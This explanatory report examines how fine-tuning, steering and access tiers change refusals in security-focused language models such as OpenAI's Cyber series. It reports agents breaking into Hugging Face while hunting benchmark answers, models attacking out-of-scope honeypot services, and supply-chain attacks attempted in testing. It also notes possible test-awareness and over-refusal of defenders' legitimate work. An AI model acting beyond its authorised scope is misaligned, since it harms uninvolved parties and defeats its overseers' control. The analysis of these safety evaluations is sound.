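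There is little evidence on how steering affects field skill. The medical model's accuracy on MedQA went from 13.1% to 12.7%, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so this test can't show that steering preserved medical knowledge. A mathematics model's score fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, which is more informative. Both tests used the faster version and a more permissive prompt for the aligned model, so they don't measure the skill of the set-up that produced the safety results.

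Steering can make a specialised model that still refuses harmful requests well less safe. Chawla and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on wealth management, and it responded safely to 81.4% of the WildJailbreak requests. Steering the model with AlignBeam lowered this rate to 62.9%, and the model refused 53 of 100 harmless requests.

Guiding a model throughout its answer can also make it less accurate, as Gan, Li and Luo (2026) found with a different method in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*. When Qwen3-8B guided a mathematics model, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. In 84.8% of the wrong cases, the text contained the correct answer, but Qwen had kept the model writing past the point where it would have stopped, and the marking program read a later number. With Llama 3.1 8B as the guide, accuracy was still 76.1%. AlignBeam's short window should avoid most of this problem.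 Gan and colleagues instead propose steering the specialised model's activations, so that the guide never overrides its stopping point.

For security work, the choice of aligned model matters most, because AlignBeam passes on that model's refusal behaviour. General models refused some of the legitimate defenders' prompts that Campbell and colleagues collected, so a specialised model that had learned to answer those prompts could start refusing them again.

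### An order of trial for a small team

The order below is a judgement based on this evidence, because no study has compared the methods in a security model. It assumes a team fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model with about 8 billion weights.

The first run can use LoRA, a low learning rate and no special protection. The team then compares the original and specialised models on harmful requests, legitimate security requests and the tasks it set aside. If the specialised model still refuses harmful requests as reliably as the original, the team can stop there. Paramkusham's average rise of 3.3 points and the result for CyberXP_Agent suggest that some teams will have little to repair.

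If harmful compliance has risen, better training data is the next thing to try. A few hundred of the original model's own refusals, with a similar number of fully answered security requests, can teach the model which requests to refuse and which to answer. Editing the model along one refusal direction probably can't separate the two as precisely. The team can read a sample of the data before training, and train with several seeds because the replay results varied so much.

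Weight repair comes next, or first if the team did not train the model and has no access to the data. It takes minutes and is easy to undo. The team needs to try several repair strengths and reject any that makes the model accept noticeably fewer legitimate security requests, even if the refusal score is good. DPO is worth the extra work once analysts have collected pairs that show the model wrongly refusing or complying.

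RefusalGuard is better tried later, because it requires a different training method and its harmfulness ratings need explaining. AlignBeam is best kept for a model whose refusals are weak and whose weights the team cannot change. Before using it, the team should compare it with a fixed refusal phrase and an ordinary safety filter on requests from its own analysts.

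## Security models trained to refuse less

Fine-tuning an assistant on incident reports may weaken its refusals by accident, but some developers weaken refusals on purpose. In 2026 OpenAI released four models trained to accept security requests that its general models refuse. It offers them only to customers whose identity and work it has checked, and the weaker refusals are part of what these customers pay for.

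### Why the wording of a request is not enough

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user asking for a program that demonstrates the React flaw CVE-2025-55182. A defender needs to run such a program against a test server before and after an update to confirm that the patch works, but an intruder could send the same request.

The general GPT-5.5 declined and offered a version checker and detection rules instead. For a vetted user, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable test server and a program to exploit it. When the user then asked for a test against a live address, GPT-5.5 refused even with vetted access, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tested it on the local server. Nothing in the prompt showed who owned the live address, and a user could have lied about it. OpenAI therefore bases much of the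 decision whether to help on what it knows about the account.

Security teams have long hired people to attack their own systems, a practice called penetration testing. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI developers have not yet accepted this logic and that most avoid offensive skill altogether. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Similarly, in the competition prompts collected by Campbell and colleagues, stating that the work was authorised made refusal more likely. Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content, which avoids relying on the user's word but gives an intruder and a defender the same answer to the same request.

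### Skill and permission

A security model can differ from a general one in what it is able to do and in what it agrees to do. Test scores often mix the two:

share of tasks solved = share attempted × share solved among those attempted.

A model that refuses everything scores zero, however skilled it is. Training that only removes the refusals could therefore look like a large gain in ability.

OpenAI's first model of this kind, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came out in April. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* reports that the model has a lower threshold for accepting security requests and adds the ability to work out what a compiled program does without its source code.

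GPT-5.5-Cyber is the clearest example of a security model trained to refuse less. OpenAI offered it as a limited preview in May, and The Hacker News (2026) dates its release to June. OpenAI said it had trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. For most security work, the company still recommended GPT-5.5 with vetted access.

In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, and divided its access programme, Daybreak, into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general models without the outer filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them the specially trained models. OpenAI compared the two by measuring how often each carried out requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or gaining higher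 privileges on a machine.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard, with outer filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters added only half a point, so nearly all of Sol's refusals on this test came from the model itself. The other 93 points came with the further training. Most of that gain is probably greater willingness rather than new skill, because the test measures how often a model responds and Sol could already do a good deal of this work. But OpenAI wrote the test and built it around the kind of requests that general models refuse, so the results are little guide to how often a defender doing ordinary work would be refused.

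The same test can't show whether GPT-5.6-Cyber also refuses less outside security. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare it with Sol on harmful requests about fraud or chemical weapons, where a rise in compliance would be an unintended loss of safety.

The skill results were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, and on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than Sol on a test that also graded the written report, which OpenAI attributes to the model's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test that leaves more of the target's protections switched on. Sol's lead there narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit from 300 turns to 600, so GPT-5.6-Cyber may have been slower rather than less able. The Next Web concluded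 that GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at the narrow offensive task but not uniformly better at the wider job.

### What GPT-6 Cyber added

GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is a version of the general model GPT-6 Astra. It beats Astra on most security tasks, including tasks that Astra attempted without refusing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The comparison on attempted tasks is the one that measures skill, because it excludes tasks on which Astra scored nothing only because it refused.

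Individual scores are harder to interpret. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, while Astra, with Daybreak Blue access, refused them all. This gap reflects a difference in what the models are permitted to do, so it doesn't measure Astra's skill. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies that the test had about 20. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%.

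In a test of finding flaws in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws (its recall) and Astra found 32%. The two models could be equally skilled and still show this gap if Astra refused about a fifth of the work. OpenAI's general statement about tasks that Astra did not refuse makes this explanation less likely, but the statement covers most tasks, not all.

Comparisons with older models may also overstate the effect of security training. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the same testing system, GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and GPT-5.6 Sol for 166. But GPT-6 Cyber is built on Astra, a newer general model than Sol, so part of both gains may come from Astra rather than from the security training.

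An outside assessment by the AI security lab Irregular found a smaller gap between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that Irregular judged the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

### Staying within the authorised scope

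A model that refuses less can also do damage that its user never asked for. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the solutions to ExploitGym. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both with reduced refusals for security work, according to Shivam in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Everyone in this case was authorised and nobody intended to attack Hugging Face, so no identity check would have prevented the break-in.

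OpenAI built a test around this kind of failure. In ExploitGym Honeypot, the model works on a hard task while poorly protected services, which OpenAI left weak on purpose, sit within its reach. If the model attacks one of them, the run counts as a violation. Riley gives the results from OpenAI's launch:

| Model | Safety instructions in the prompt | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | 5.51% |
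| GPT-6 Cyber | No | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | None observed |

The improvement is nearly eightyfold, but its cause is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. However, OpenAI's account of Astra's safety had already reported that Astra stayed within scope better than Sol. A Honeypot score for Astra would show how much the security training added.

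The test may also have resembled the model's training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the news site CyberScoop, reports that training included a simulated evaluation that mimicked the Hugging Face incident. A model trained on one such simulation should do well on another, but may do less well when the tempting target looks different. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this awareness as one of the limitations of its alignment results for Astra.

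Even if n independent runs produce no violations, the true violation rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean runs, it could still be as high as one in 1,000, which matters to a customer who starts thousands of agents a week.

In other tests, the underlying general models have acted outside their permitted scope. The UK AI Security Institute asked agents to attack simulated networks, named several systems as out of scope, and gave the agents live internet access. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events the institute identified, and another company's models for the rest. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes scope violations by Astra in independent tests. Gooding wrote it for Socket, which sells protection against supply chain attacks but is also one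 of OpenAI's partners.

### What takes the place of refusals

OpenAI controls the Daybreak models through identity checks, legal declarations by the customer, restrictions on use, account security and monitoring. Identity checks don't stop someone who takes over an approved account, so OpenAI required individual users to adopt phishing-resistant login methods from June and physical security keys from September. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from approved networks by default.

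Monitoring is meant to catch an approved user who does something unapproved, or a model that does so by itself. Help Net Security reports that with GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added or strengthened checks for actions outside the user's authorisation and for the riskiest kinds of help. OpenAI also urges customers to run the models in isolated environments without access to sensitive systems, to write down which systems and actions are in scope, and to have a program review risky actions before the agent takes them. Much of this protection depends on the customer, since a team that connects the agent to its production network and skips the review removes two of the safeguards.

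In May, OpenAI said it would continue to block vetted users of GPT-5.5 from using it to steal credentials, spread malware or attack other people's systems. It has since loosened these limits for Daybreak Red. In August, OpenAI gave an example of useful compliance in which the user requested a tool that gets past the Mac's password store and reads the browser's saved cookies. GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused the request, but GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to it. Such a tool can be used in an authorised test, but also to steal credentials.

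Training can also make a model refuse more for some users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk than from other users. A single harmful-compliance rate would not show that the same general model can apply different limits to different people.

OpenAI's competitors use similar arrangements. According to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the security guardrails. Anthropic's Glasswing gave vetted users abilities that its public models might block, and in October the company rebuilt its verification programme around three tiers. Google's offer sounds closer to Daybreak Blue than to Red, because it is a general model with protections removed rather than a separately trained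 one.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls works well for a model whose weights are public. Cisco sets rules for the use of Foundation-Sec-8B, but once someone has downloaded the weights, the company cannot see the prompts, suspend the account or check who owns the target. The user can delete the system prompt and leave out the recommended safety filter. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse some requests, which further training can weaken, sometimes by accident.

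The developer of an open model therefore cannot reduce refusals for defenders without reducing them for everyone else, including attackers. The small open models are much less capable than GPT-6 Cyber, which limits both the harm attackers can do with them and the help they give defenders.

Open security models can run on an isolated network, which no access tier offers. OpenAI's Cyber models run on OpenAI's computers, so a team on such a network can't use them even if OpenAI would approve the team. Its practical choice is an open model with fewer outside controls, and the team has to supply the logging and access rules itself.

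### The dispute over access

The case for tiers begins with OpenAI's argument that attackers will soon use AI at great speed and scale, and that defenders need the same abilities first. The strongest evidence is what its researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber. They found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has already shipped fixes for many of them. They also found 948 Linux vulnerabilities, of which 588 were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each working exploit.

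Those figures are also a reason for caution, because an intruder with the same model could have run the same search without reporting the results. Finding flaws is now faster than repairing them. OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches, and work on other fixes was continuing. Releasing the model to everyone then would have helped attackers exploit flaws before they were repaired.

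Some researchers outside the top tier told TechCrunch that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's August test partly supports this complaint, since a Blue user got help with only 2.0% of the requests. However, Blue is meant for code review, malware analysis and incident response, and most defenders never need to attack a live system.

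Access also depends on money and status. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a select group of Red customers, and its early users include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which already have strong security teams. A small water company would benefit more from the help but is less likely to complete an application. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. The subsidies could narrow this gap, but only for organisations with someone who can judge the model's findings.

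Other critics doubt that the controls are sufficient. Vetting establishes who a customer is, but harm depends on what the customer or the model does afterwards. OpenAI also decides who gets access, sells it, monitors for misuse and designs most of the tests used to show that the arrangement is safe. It has published completion rates and scope violations, but more useful figures for this dispute would be how often it catches approved users misusing the models, how long detection takes, and how many legitimate applicants it turns away.

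Much also depends on how far open models lag behind. If attackers can get nearly the same ability from a downloaded model, strict access tiers mostly slow down defenders. If the gap is even several months, the tiers give maintainers time to fix the flaws the stronger model finds, provided approved users report them.
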